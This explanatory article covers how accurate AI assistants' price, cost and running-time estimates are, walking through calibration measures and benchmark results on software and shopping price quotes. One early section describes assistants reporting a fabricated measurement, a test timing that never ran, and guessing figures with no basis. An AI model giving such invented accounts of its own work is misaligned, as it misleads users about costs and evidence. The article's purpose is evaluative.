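# How accurate AI assistants' cost and time estimates are, and how to check them

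## Kinds of figure an assistant gives and how accuracy is measured

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built around a large language model, a system trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People often ask them what a piece of software costs, how long a job will run, or how many days of work a project needs. A statement that gives such a number is a quantitative claim. Some of these claims come from a price list or a clock, some come from arithmetic on assumptions, and some have no basis, but assistants often word all three the same way.

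Suppose someone who wants to train a small AI model on rented hardware asks an assistant what the training will cost and how long it will take. The assistant replies that a suitable server rents for $24 an hour, that its own test of 100 training steps took 40 seconds, that the full 180,000 steps will take about 20 hours, and that the total will be $480. These invented figures are consistent, since 180,000 steps at 0.4 seconds each take 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours, but each of the four needs different evidence to support it.

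The hourly price is a looked-up fact. It is true if the cloud provider charges $24 for that machine, in that region and on those terms, on the day the customer rents it. Readers can check this on the provider's current price page if they match the item exactly. Claude, for instance, has no single price per token (a small unit of text). Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50.

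The total of $480 is a calculation, 20 hours times $24. Anyone can check the arithmetic by redoing the multiplication, but that doesn't show whether the customer will really pay $480, because the $24 is a price and the 20 hours is a guess about the future. The total may also leave something out, such as storage or the hours lost when a run crashes. To check for these problems, a reader needs the formula with every input written out.

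The figure of 20 hours for the job is a forecast, so it can't be confirmed until the run finishes. Until then, a reader can check how accurate similar forecasts have been and what this one is based on, which is a short test and the assumption that later steps will run as fast as the first hundred. One result reveals little about the forecaster, because a sensible forecast is sometimes wrong and a careless one sometimes right.

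"My test took 40 seconds" reports a measurement. It is true only if the assistant ran the test and the clock showed 40 seconds, and the evidence is a record of the run that does not depend on the assistant's account. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction between a flight-booking program's statement that it has booked a flight and the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. If no test ran, the 40 seconds is a fabricated figure, meaning a number presented as a fact or a measurement that no source, calculation or measurement produced. It is still fabricated if a real test would have taken 40 seconds. In this example, the 20 hours and the $480 both depend on the 40 seconds, so they would be unsupported too.

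The wording of a figure often doesn't show which kind it is. "Training takes 20 hours" could be a quote from documentation, a forecast or a measurement, so the reader has to ask where the number came from. An assistant can also give no number and say that it doesn't know, which is called abstention. Models often guess instead, partly because training has tended to reward lucky guesses over admitting ignorance.

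### What a language model has to draw on

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each often a word or part of one. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which a tokenizer can split into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token of ordinary English at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The model produces its answer one token at a time, following patterns it learned in training. It produces digits the same way as words, and this process includes no check that a price is one somebody charges.

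Tokens are also the unit companies use to bill for model use. By the rule of thumb above, a 1,500-word document is about 2,000 tokens, which costs 0.8 cents at Opus 5.5's input price. A 750-word answer is about 1,000 tokens and costs 2 cents at the output price. Before answering, reasoning models also write tokens that the user never sees. OpenAI bills these as output, and at $20 per million, 9,000 of them would add 18 cents. A customer can count the input tokens before sending a request, but that count does not predict how many tokens the model will write, so even the cost of a single answer is partly a forecast.

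The learned patterns come from text that developers gathered up to some date, the training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model cannot answer accurately about later events without an outside source and, less visibly, may blend outdated facts into otherwise sound reasoning. For example, a model might correctly multiply the right number of hours by last year's hourly price and get the wrong total. Anthropic lists a recent cutoff for Opus 5.5, June 2026, but has since released Fable 5.2, so Opus 5.5 would have to look up the newer model's price, which Anthropic's *Build frontier agents on the Claude Platform* gives as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

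The cutoff is also less sharp than a single date suggests. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* distinguishes the end of the training data from an earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff". The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information through July 2025, but considered its knowledge most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. Companies also define the term differently. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a stated date may cover only the main stage of training, while data from later stages adds a small amount of newer information.

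A model may also repeat outdated information because it learned from more old text than new. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test built on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, offers this as one possible reason why models fall back on the old map even when they know about the change. The same may happen with a cloud price that stood for three years and changed last spring. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* also describes model knowledge as solid on frequent, well-covered topics and thin on rare, recent or niche ones, so a model is more likely to be right about a famous chip's list price than a small regional provider's.

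Besides its training, a model can use information from the conversation, such as an invoice the user pasted in, or from tools, such as a web search or a clock. Giving a model outside information to base its answer on is called grounding. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls. It can write a request to run a command, but other software, called the harness, has to run the command and return the result to the model. The harness also supplies instructions and keeps records of earlier steps. A model that works through a task over many steps in this way is called an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both for programming work, are well-known harnesses. Some engineers call the instructions and tool descriptions the "scaffold" and use "harness"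 only for the loop that runs everything.

A test of an agent tests the model and the harness together, so the same model may give a current price in one product and an old one in another. Estimates of running time depend on the harness even more. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) note in *AgentTime* that a language model has no internal clock and can only infer the time from its context, for example from timestamps in a tool's output. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, distinguishes a model's knowledge about durations, which it picks up from text, from experience of its own running, which it lacks.

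A reader can use this to check the 40 seconds in the example. An assistant in a plain chat window that cannot run code cannot have timed anything, so any timing it claims to have measured is fabricated. Where there is a harness, the reader can check its records. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes one such record, the session, as an append-only log of everything that happened, meaning that the system adds entries and never rewrites old ones. If the test ran, the log should contain the command and its output.

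### Comparing estimates with actual values

The simplest measure of accuracy is the estimate ratio, which is the estimate divided by the actual value. A forecast of 20 hours for a job that took 10 has a ratio of 2. A ratio above 1 is an overestimate, and a ratio below 1 is an underestimate.

The ordinary average of these ratios can be misleading. An estimate four times too long has a ratio of 4, and one four times too short has a ratio of 0.25. Their average is about 2.1, which wrongly suggests a lean towards overestimates. Their geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n ratios) is 1, which correctly shows no lean either way but doesn't show that both estimates were badly off. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko therefore also compute a typical miss by inverting every ratio below 1, so that 0.25 becomes 4, and then taking the geometric mean.

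The table below gives the minutes that five invented tasks took and what three invented assistants predicted.

| | Actual | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a web page | 5 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Add a button | 10 | 40 | 20 | 14 |
| Write a set of tests | 20 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Upgrade a library | 40 | 160 | 20 | 28 |
| Move a site to a new server | 80 | 320 | 20 | 40 |
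| *Average ratio (geometric mean)* | | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| *Typical miss* | | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| *Rank correlation* | | 1 | undefined | 1 |
| *Log correlation* | | 1 | undefined | 1 |
| *Slope* | | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Assistant A's estimates are all four times too long, so a budget based on them would be four times too big. Ranking the tasks by these estimates still gives the right order, and someone who has noticed the pattern can divide each estimate by four to get the correct time.

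Assistant B guesses 20 minutes for everything. Its average ratio is 1 and its typical miss is smaller than A's, but the user learns nothing about any particular task because B gives the same answer for a five-minute task and an eighty-minute one. The average is right only because 20 happens to be in the middle of these five times. If every task had taken ten times as long, the same guess would have had an average ratio of 0.1.

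Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A's guesses rise and fall with the actual times, but B's correlation is undefined because its guesses never vary. Rank correlation uses only the order of the values. Log correlation uses their logarithms, so that going from 5 minutes to 10 counts as much as going from 5 hours to 10. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses both for the length of software tasks. The choice of correlation matters a great deal when values span several orders of magnitude. For example, a fourth assistant might get the five tasks exactly backwards, predicting 80, 40, 20, 10 and 5 minutes, and then correctly predict 1,000 minutes for a sixth. Its ordinary correlation would be 0.99 because the longest task outweighs the others, while its log correlation would be 0.45 and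 its rank correlation −0.14.

Assistant C shows compression: its estimates vary less than the true values, so it overestimates the short tasks and underestimates the long ones. Correlation misses this completely, since C scores 1 on both versions. To measure it, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fit a straight line to the logarithms,

log(estimate) = α + β · log(actual) + error,

and call the slope β the compression exponent. At β = 1 estimates grow in proportion to the actual times, and at β = 0 they do not grow at all. C's slope of 0.5 means that a task four times as long gets an estimate only twice as long. A slope of 1 is no proof of accuracy, as A shows.

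### Confidence and ranges

All of these measures assess only the estimated number. Assistants can also state how sure they are of an estimate, and calibration is how closely that stated confidence matches how often the estimates are right. If a well-calibrated assistant quotes 100 prices and says it is 90% sure of each, about 90 should be correct.

A forecast of running time will almost never be right to the minute, so it is natural to ask for a range, such as "90% sure that it will take between 15 and 30 hours". Coverage is the share of such ranges that contain the true value, and it should be 90% for 90% ranges. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) calls a model overconfident when its ranges are so narrow that coverage falls below the stated level, and underconfident when coverage is above that level.

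Judging coverage takes a fair number of cases. Out of twenty 90% ranges, 18 should contain the true value on average, but if the cases are independent, even a perfectly calibrated assistant will get 16 or fewer about 13% of the time. A good scoring rule also penalises ranges that are wider than they need to be. Assistant B could reach 100% coverage by giving the range "4 to 100 minutes" for each of the five tasks, but that wouldn't help the user choose which one to start before lunch.

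## Do stated ranges contain the true figure? The FermiEval test

A Fermi question asks for a rough estimate of a number that is hard to look up, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. In October 2025, Epstein and colleagues at Stanford University used such questions to build FermiEval, which tests whether the ranges that language models state contain the true figure as often as they should.

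The questions come from Science Olympiad, an American school competition, and every answer is a power of ten written as its exponent, so 3 means about 1,000 and −1 means about 0.1. The researchers used 500 questions to work out a correction and another 500 for testing. They told each model to reason briefly and finish with two whole numbers, L and U, giving a range from 10^L to 10^U that it was 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8% sure contained the answer. If a model was sure enough of a single power of ten, it could make L and U the same.

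The main models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model from xAI (Grok-3-mini in the paper's text, but Grok-4-fast in its results table). These were small, cheap models from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are now outdated.

On average, ranges stated with 99% confidence contained the true answer about 65% of the time. This share also hardly changed with the stated confidence. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%, so asking for a 99% range instead of a 90% one made the range barely more likely to contain the true answer.

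Some of this shortfall may come from errors in the answer key. The key says it would take 10^13 pennies to cover Pennsylvania. But about 2,750 pennies fit on a square metre and the state covers about 119 billion square metres, so the true figure is roughly 3 × 10^14. The test would count a range of 10^14 to 10^15 as a miss, even though it contains that figure. This is one of only four example questions printed in the paper. If the key contains many such errors, they would lower measured coverage at every confidence level.

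### The Winkler score

Coverage alone would reward a model for giving enormous ranges. Epstein and colleagues therefore also use the Winkler score, which takes its name from the statistician Robert Winkler. For one question it is

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from the range to the true answer),

where α is the share of ranges that may miss, so 0.1 for 90% ranges. The distance is zero if the range contains the answer, and lower scores are better.

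One FermiEval question asks how much force, in newtons, acts on a tennis ball served at 120 miles per hour. The answer is 3, or about 1,000 newtons. Here is how four possible 90% ranges would score:

| L to U | In newtons | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 100 to 10,000 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −3 to 9 | 0.001 to 1 billion | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 1 to 2 | 10 to 100 | 1 | 20 × 1 | 21 |
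| 0 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 1 | 20 × 2 | 41 |

The range from −3 to 9 contains the answer but is too wide to be useful, and it receives a 12-point penalty for its width. The last two ranges are narrow but miss the answer, and the penalty grows with the size of the miss. *FinBench* (2026), a test of financial forecasts that uses the same score, calls the first fault "cowardice" and the second "recklessness".

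Because the multiplier is 20, an honest 90% range gets the best score on average. Raising the upper end by a small amount always adds that amount to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 20 times that amount if the truth lies even higher. Raising it is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance that the truth lies higher is above 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to lowering the lower end, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side. For 99% ranges the multiplier is 200, so scores at different confidence levels can't be compared.

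### Correcting the ranges

If a model's ranges are too narrow in a regular way, its past misses show how much to widen the next one. Epstein and colleagues did this with a method called split-conformal prediction. Suppose an assistant gave 90% ranges for the running times of nine jobs, and all nine have since finished. (The figures are invented.)

| Job | Stated range (hours) | Actual (hours) | Miss (hours) |
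|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 to 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 to 10 | 8 | −2 |
| 4 | 5 to 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 to 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 to 9 | 15 | 6 |
| 7 | 2 to 8 | 5 | −3 |
| 8 | 6 to 9 | 11 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 to 11 | 5 | 4 |

The miss is how far the actual time fell outside the range. If the time fell inside, the miss is minus the distance to the nearer end. Only four of the nine ranges contain the actual time.

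Sorted from smallest to largest, the misses are −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6. The cut-off's position in this list is the number of jobs plus one, multiplied by 0.9 and rounded up if necessary. For nine jobs, that is 0.9 × (9 + 1) = 9, so the cut-off is the ninth miss, 6 hours. The assistant now estimates that a new job will take 8 to 11 hours. Widening that range by 6 hours at each end gives 2 to 17 hours.

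This works because, if the new job is of the same kind as the other nine, its miss is equally likely to take any place when all ten are ranked by size. It therefore has a one in ten chance of being the largest. If it isn't the largest, it is at most 6 hours, and the widened range contains the actual time. By the same reasoning, the method needs at least nine past cases for 90% ranges and 99 for 99% ranges.

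Nine cases are enough for the formula, but the result depends heavily on luck. In the example, job 6 alone sets the cut-off. The 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of nine jobs the user might have had, and about 13% of those sets would give a cut-off so low that the ranges contain the true figure less than 80% of the time. With FermiEval's 500 calibration questions, the cut-off for 90% ranges is the 451st smallest miss, so a single odd case matters little.

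In FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to the stated level for all three main models. It also improved their average Winkler score, where lower is better, from 29 to 22 at the 90% level and from 293 to 119 at the 99% level. The score improved because widening the ranges added less to it than the prevented misses would have.

All of this assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. FermiEval's test questions meet this condition because they come from the same collection, but a customer's next question may not. If a cloud provider raises its prices, misses from before the change don't reflect the increase. Unfamiliar jobs cause the same problem. The nine jobs above took between 5 and 15 hours, and an extra 6 hours at each end would be a poor safety margin for a 300-hour migration or a program the assistant has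 never run.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) adjust for differences in size by dividing each error by the width of the stated range, so wider ranges get larger corrections. They recommend at least 15 calibration questions for each combination of model and subject, and warn that the correction may still fail for groups of questions unlike those used to calculate it.

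### Reading the model's own probabilities

An easier method needs no past cases. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Epstein and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer with just the power of ten and read the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They added up these probabilities, starting with the largest, until the total passed the stated confidence. For example, if the stated confidence was 90% and the model gave 60% to "3", 25% to "2" and 10% to "4", the three would total 95%, and the range would run from 2 to 4.

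This raised coverage from 63% to 85% at the 90% level and from 64% to 90% at the 99% level. The Winkler score improved at 95% and 99% but got worse at 90%, where the penalty for wider ranges outweighed the benefit of fewer misses. The conformal correction scored better at all three levels and comes with a guarantee that this method lacks. The researchers could test only GPT-4o-mini because the other two companies did not provide enough of the probabilities. An ordinary chat window doesn't show these probabilities.

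### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

Epstein and colleagues also propose an explanation for the flat coverage, which they call the perception tunnel. They suppose that a model has a sound overall estimate of how likely each answer is, but that each reply uses only part of that estimate as if it were the whole. The part used would vary from reply to reply.

If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 90% range for the slice contains 90% of that, or about 59% of the whole, and a 99% range contains about 64%. Coverage should therefore rise only slightly between the two levels, roughly in line with the nearly flat results for GPT-4o-mini.

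The hypothesis suggests that asking the same question many times and building a new range from the replies would help. For a 90% range, the new lower end is the value that 5% of the stated lower ends fall below, and the new upper end is the value that 5% of the stated upper ends exceed. The paper proves that with enough replies this gives the right range, provided the hypothesis is true. But it offers no direct evidence that models use such slices, and errors in the answer key could also keep coverage flat. The remedy also depends on the model's overall picture being right, since a model that has learned a price of $2 an hour for a server that now costs $24 could give a hundred different ranges around $2.

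### Tests of newer models

Models released since then still state ranges that are too narrow, but how much too narrow depends on the questions. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 forecasting questions drawn from news articles, such as how large the year's silver shortage would be. The models could search about 320,000 older articles before giving a 90% range. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage, at 79.1%. GPT-5.4 reached 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2 came last with 61.5%.

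Newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company, though the gain could be small. GPT-5.4's coverage was less than one percentage point higher than GPT-5.1's, and its Winkler score was worse. Three models also gave ranges at the 80%, 90% and 95% confidence levels. They widened their ranges as the level rose, but not by enough, so coverage fell further short of the stated level. GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68% when the prompt for a range didn't specify a confidence level.

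Coverage also fell as the true values grew. Most models' coverage was above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000. Questions with large answers may simply be harder, but the drop is still a reason for caution about a model's range for a token count in the millions or a six-figure bill.

Hobor and colleagues found much lower coverage with models of similar age, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked the models for 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and the 95% ranges contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time. The prompt's wording may explain part of this, because it asked for a "95% confidence interval". In a survey report, that phrase usually refers to sampling error, which can be far smaller than a model's uncertainty about the answer.

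The conformal correction restored coverage to nearly 95% in most cases by widening the ranges, typically with a multiplier between 2 and 5. Hobor and colleagues describe this as widening the ranges two to five times, but their formula applies the multiplier on both sides of the central estimate, so the final range is four to ten times as wide as the original.

Longer reasoning does not reliably help. In QuantSightBench, it raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73% but did not help GPT-5.1, and Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit across models. In their small trial of web search, searching made the estimates of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro less accurate.

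Even when a range is too narrow, its width can help indicate how far off the estimate is. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight estimation tasks, five of them Fermi questions. Wider ranges tended to go with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.57. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) found only a weak link between confidence and accuracy in somewhat older models. An unusually wide range is therefore a reason to check a figure, but a figure isn't necessarily reliable because its range is narrow.

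Widening a range doesn't help much if it is centered too far from the true figure. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) had DeepSeek V4 Pro forecast the results of machine-learning experiments, and its 80% ranges contained the result 51% of the time. With a written explanation of the planned change added to the prompt, the ranges were 21% wider but contained the result 49% of the time. *CausalDS* (2026) had models estimate from data how much a treatment changes an outcome, and every model's ranges contained the true effect less often than they should have. GPT-6 Astra's 95% ranges contained it 46% of the time. Across the models, 27% of the ranges that missed did so because the central estimate was off.

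Models do better on some questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true probabilities. Five reasoning models from 2025 gave an average probability of 53.5%, when the true average was 54.2%. Six models without extended reasoning gave an average of 66.5%, when the true average was 52.8%. Life tables are widely published, and the researchers chose the width of the range, so the model only had to supply a probability. The result doesn't show which of these made the task easier.

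Training may also improve stated ranges. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting system on questions about real events once the outcomes were known. Its score for numerical ranges clearly improved, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions changed by only 1.3 percentage points. To improve ranges for running times and costs, the same approach would need a steady supply of finished jobs and paid bills.

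## Software prices quoted from web searches

A software subscription usually has a published price that a web search can find. *How Accurately Does a Search-Grounded AI Model Quote Software Pricing?* describes CostBench's test of how well AI assistants find these prices. CostBench, a website that records software prices, ran the test on 12 and 13 July 2026 using Google Search and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, cheap Google model from 2025.

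For each of 110 products, the test included one question about the product's monthly price and specific price tiers, and another about the monthly and yearly cost for a team of 25 users. A program then compared the amounts, currencies and billing periods in the answers with CostBench's records.

The monthly prices matched for 89 products (81%), but the team totals matched for only 37 (34%). CostBench flagged another 60 team answers for review and classed 24 of those as fabricated totals. Some of the 24 relied on a team plan that did not exist or a discount that the vendor did not offer. Others used the real price of a different product, so they were not strictly fabricated. CostBench doesn't give a count for each kind.

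The team question is harder because vendors rarely publish a total for 25 people, so the model has to pick a plan, find its price per seat, work out the billing period and multiply. The scoring was also strict, because the worst claim in an answer decided the verdict. A correct price per seat did not make up for a wrong total.

### What search added

CostBench also asked the same model both questions about each of 20 products, with and without search. The model declined to give a price in 24 of 40 answers without search, but only once with search. When it gave a price from memory, it was right about half the time, mostly on well-known products whose prices rarely change.

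That means roughly 8 correct prices and 8 doubtful ones without search. With search, 17 of the 20 monthly answers were correct. CostBench doesn't give the team result for these 20 products, but if it was close to the 34% in the main test, about 7 of the team answers were correct. Search would then have tripled the correct answers to about 24 and nearly doubled the doubtful ones to about 15. Users may not check a confident total against the vendor's price page, as they would know to do after a refusal.

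How often a model declines to give a price also varies between tests. Toolradar's *AI Assistants Name the Right SaaS Price Only 20% of the Time* (2026) covers software sold by online subscription, known as SaaS. In Toolradar's August run, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without web access, named a price about four times in five and got most of them wrong. Toolradar's questions covered only the cheapest paid plan, while CostBench's covered every tier or a team total. Toolradar also chose products that its editors rate highly, while CostBench's products were not chosen by popularity. Either difference might make a model more likely to guess on Toolradar's test.

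Toolradar repeated its test on 1 September with newer models, again without search. Of 210 answers, 43 were correct, 31 were wrong and 136 gave no usable price. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash declined most of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered, and was right 47% of the time and wrong 36%. It gave the $20 price of Plus for ChatGPT's cheapest paid plan, although OpenAI had added an $8 plan called Go. Toolradar promotes a service that supplies assistants with current prices, so it benefits from results like these.

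### A 25-seat quote worked by hand

Suppose a vendor offers two plans with annual billing, Starter at $12 per user per month and Business at $20. Business costs $24 if the customer pays month by month. A team of 25 needs Business for a year and will pay annually, so the correct total is $6,000. The table shows what happens if an assistant gets one or two of the inputs wrong. (The prices and the exchange rate are invented.)

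| Mistake | Calculation | Annual total | Estimate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 × $20 × 12 | $6,000 | 1.00 |
| Uses the Starter plan | 25 × $12 × 12 | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Uses the month-by-month price | 25 × $24 × 12 | $7,200 | 1.20 |
| Reads $20 as €20 and converts at $1.15 to the euro | 25 × $23 × 12 | $6,900 | 1.15 |
| Invents a 15% team discount | 25 × $17 × 12 | $5,100 | 0.85 |
| Uses the month-by-month price and invents the discount | 25 × $20.40 × 12 | $6,120 | 1.02 |

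The multiplication is correct in every row, so redoing it would reveal none of these mistakes. In the last row, two errors nearly cancel, so the total is only 2% too high. If the customer discovers that the discount doesn't exist and removes it, the estimate rises to $7,200 and becomes less accurate.

Confusing monthly and yearly prices causes a much larger error. If the vendor's page gives the Business price as $240 per user per year and the assistant takes that as a monthly price, the total comes to $72,000. An error that large is easy to notice, but a budget of $5,100 looks as reasonable as one of $6,000.

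CostBench's team question didn't specify a plan or billing period, so $3,600, $6,000 and $7,200 would all be defensible answers for the vendor in this example. A user can avoid this ambiguity by stating the plan, billing period and currency in the question, and can also ask for the price per seat as well as the total.

### Faults in the answer key

CostBench's own records contained similar mistakes. Its staff compared the first four disputed answers from a pilot run with the vendors' websites, and in three cases the record was at fault:

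- For iXTime, a German product, the record gave the prices in dollars, but the vendor charges in euros.
- For Render, a hosting platform, the record listed sizes of rented computer where the vendor mainly presents its Workspace plans.
- For ExpressVPN, the record held only the promotional two-year rates and lacked the ordinary monthly price.

In the fourth case, Scalefusion, the record was correct, since the vendor publishes only a rate with annual billing.

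A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the model was wrong, and CostBench calls an answer wrong only after a person has checked the vendor's page. Four cases are too few to show how many of the 60 flagged team answers were correct. But faulty records probably don't explain most of the drop from 81% to 34%, because CostBench scored both questions against its records and most of the monthly prices matched. Some of the drop may come from products with no single correct team total. The bill for a team of 25 on Render, for example, also depends on how much computing the team uses.

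CostBench tested one model over two days through Google's programming interface, so the results may not hold for newer models or for the Gemini app. CostBench also has a commercial interest, because a finding that assistants misquote prices could help it sell a service to software vendors. The service is tied to product pricing records and costs $300 a year per product, according to CostBench's page *How often do AI assistants retrieve a product's pricing record?* However, CostBench published its own errors, and its website was not among the sources of any of the 80 answers it checked for this.

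### When the vendor's page shows no price

An assistant with search can take a price from the vendor or from someone else. In CostBench's pilot, the vendor's own site was among the sources for 35 of 40 answers. But in the paired test, review and comparison sites appeared about 179 times and vendors' sites 47.

AIBuilder Marketplace's *Who do AI engines cite for software pricing?* (2026) found that 62 of 73 citations in ChatGPT's answers about 20 business tools led to the vendor's own site. According to the newsletter Growth Unhinged, the company's own pricing page was the first source in only 12% of answers across several assistants, though ChatGPT put it first 38% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a citation of the vendor's site may lead to a help page or blog post rather than its pricing page. AIBuilder Marketplace did not check whether the quoted prices were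 correct, but it points out that the number in large type on a pricing page is often an annual or promotional rate, which an assistant may repeat without the conditions.

Sometimes the assistant can't read the vendor's price. Many pages load their prices with JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser, and an automated reader that doesn't run it gets a page without prices. The company Siteline had a Claude agent research 100 business software products. Search Engine Journal's *AI Agents Are Failing To Read B2B Pricing, Study Warns* reports that the agent often turned to third-party sites when it couldn't find a price. It found no prices for 29% of the marketing and sales products and 30% of the customer support products, according to TechWyse's *AI Agents Are Failing To Read B2B Pricing Pages*. PPC Land reports that the agent couldn't open the pricing pages of Braze, a marketing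 platform, and used an article on Braze's site instead. That article took its figures from two outside sites, so even a citation of the vendor's own site may lead to someone else's estimate.

The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* describes "Invisible Price Tag", a study of the same problem by BeSeenByAI, a company that helps websites get cited in AI answers. BeSeenByAI checked 1,101 pricing pages and found that 32.8% showed no price to an automated reader. About four in ten of the companies behind those pages had left the price out on purpose, for instance because customers negotiate it with a salesperson. The rest had left it out by accident.

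The researchers then picked 136 websites that showed no price anywhere and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, with web search on, how much each brand costs. About 78.5% of the answers still named a price, versus 96.7% for a comparison group of 50 pages that did show one.

The 78.5% is not an error rate, because a review site may know a price that the vendor doesn't publish. The researchers looked for errors by comparing the assistants with each other. Where they could compare the answers, the assistants gave different prices for 39.2% of sites. They checked all 38 of these by hand:

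| What the researchers found | Sites |
|---|---|
| The assistants quoted different plans or billing periods | 17 |
| Wrong price for the right company | 10 |
| Price of another business with the same name | 6 |
| Practically the same price | 4 |
| Error in the researchers' own data | 1 |

Only 16 of the 38 disagreements were therefore clear errors, or about one in six of the roughly 97 sites they could compare. The most common cause was mixing up plans and billing periods, as in the 25-seat example. Agreement doesn't prove that a price is accurate, since three assistants could all repeat the same outdated review.

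The assistants disagreed about one-sixth as often when the vendor's page clearly showed the price. This supports BeSeenByAI's advice that companies should make their prices readable, but BeSeenByAI sells help with doing so and ran the test only once.

### Shopping prices

Product.ai ran a larger test on consumer goods such as laptops, televisions and mattresses. *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the test put 220 questions to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, five times each. Of these questions, 86% produced a factual conflict.

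Enter.co's *Lo que inventa la IA al buscar productos para comprar* explains that Product.ai found contradictory answers on 187 of 217 questions, or 86%. Each question had dozens of answers, so it could count as a conflict even if most of them were correct. The headline of Cawley's (2026) Tech.co article on the test, *Study: AI Shopping Assistants Are Wrong 86% of the Time*, therefore misstates the result.

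The prices were much more accurate than the headline suggests. Product.ai could check 913 quoted prices against the stores, and 85% of them matched. That is close to CostBench's 81% for monthly software prices, although the two tests used different models and products. In both, the assistants usually gave the published price but were wrong often enough to matter. Among the wrong prices Product.ai found, the median error was $300. It is hard to say whether that is large without knowing what the products cost, since $300 is a much larger share of the price of a robot vacuum cleaner than of an expensive television.

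Paying for an assistant reduced errors in some cases. Claude made potentially costly errors on 44% of questions in the free version and 21% in the paid one, while ChatGPT's paid version made them on 17%. For Gemini, menow.fr's *Vous utilisez Gemini pour acheter ?* gives 56% for the free version and 54% for the paid one. Product.ai ran the test through the companies' programming interfaces, so the figures may differ in the apps that shoppers use.

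In a separate Product.ai study of 200 questions, also described by menow.fr, Gemini contradicted itself on 30% of questions when asked each one five times. Claude did so on 26%, ChatGPT on 20% and Perplexity on 8%. Asking again is therefore an easy way to expose some unreliable prices.

Product.ai has an interest in these results too. In the press release *Demand.io Becomes Product.ai, Launching Axiomatic Intelligence as the Truth Layer for Commerce* (2026), the company presents its own product database as a more trustworthy source than the assistants it tested.

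### Home renovations, which have no list price

Some costs have no published price. The price of a new bathroom depends on the house, the materials and the contractor, so an assistant's answer is a forecast of what contractors will charge.

In *A Demand-Side Benchmark for Consumer-Facing Construction Cost Questions*, Oga put 40 Japanese renovation questions to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and later to GPT-5.5. Oga divided the largest amount of money in each answer by the smallest. The median ratio was 5 for GPT-4o, 10 for GPT-5.5 and 15 for Gemini.

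The span mixes totals with the prices of single items, so a span of 10 doesn't mean the assistant thinks the job might cost anything from 1 to 10 million yen. The widest answer had a span of 1,400 because it gave a rate of 10,000 yen per square metre and a project total of 14 million yen, which could both be correct. Longer answers also tend to have wider spans because they contain more amounts, and Oga capped the length of GPT-4o's answers but not GPT-5.5's.

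The repeated runs have the same weakness. Oga asked GPT-5.5 five times about repairing a leaking roof, and the median span was 200, with a standard deviation of 78. Oga concludes that homeowners get materially different figures each time. But the span can change just because one answer mentions a cheap tube of sealant and the next doesn't, so its variation doesn't measure how much the estimated repair cost changed.

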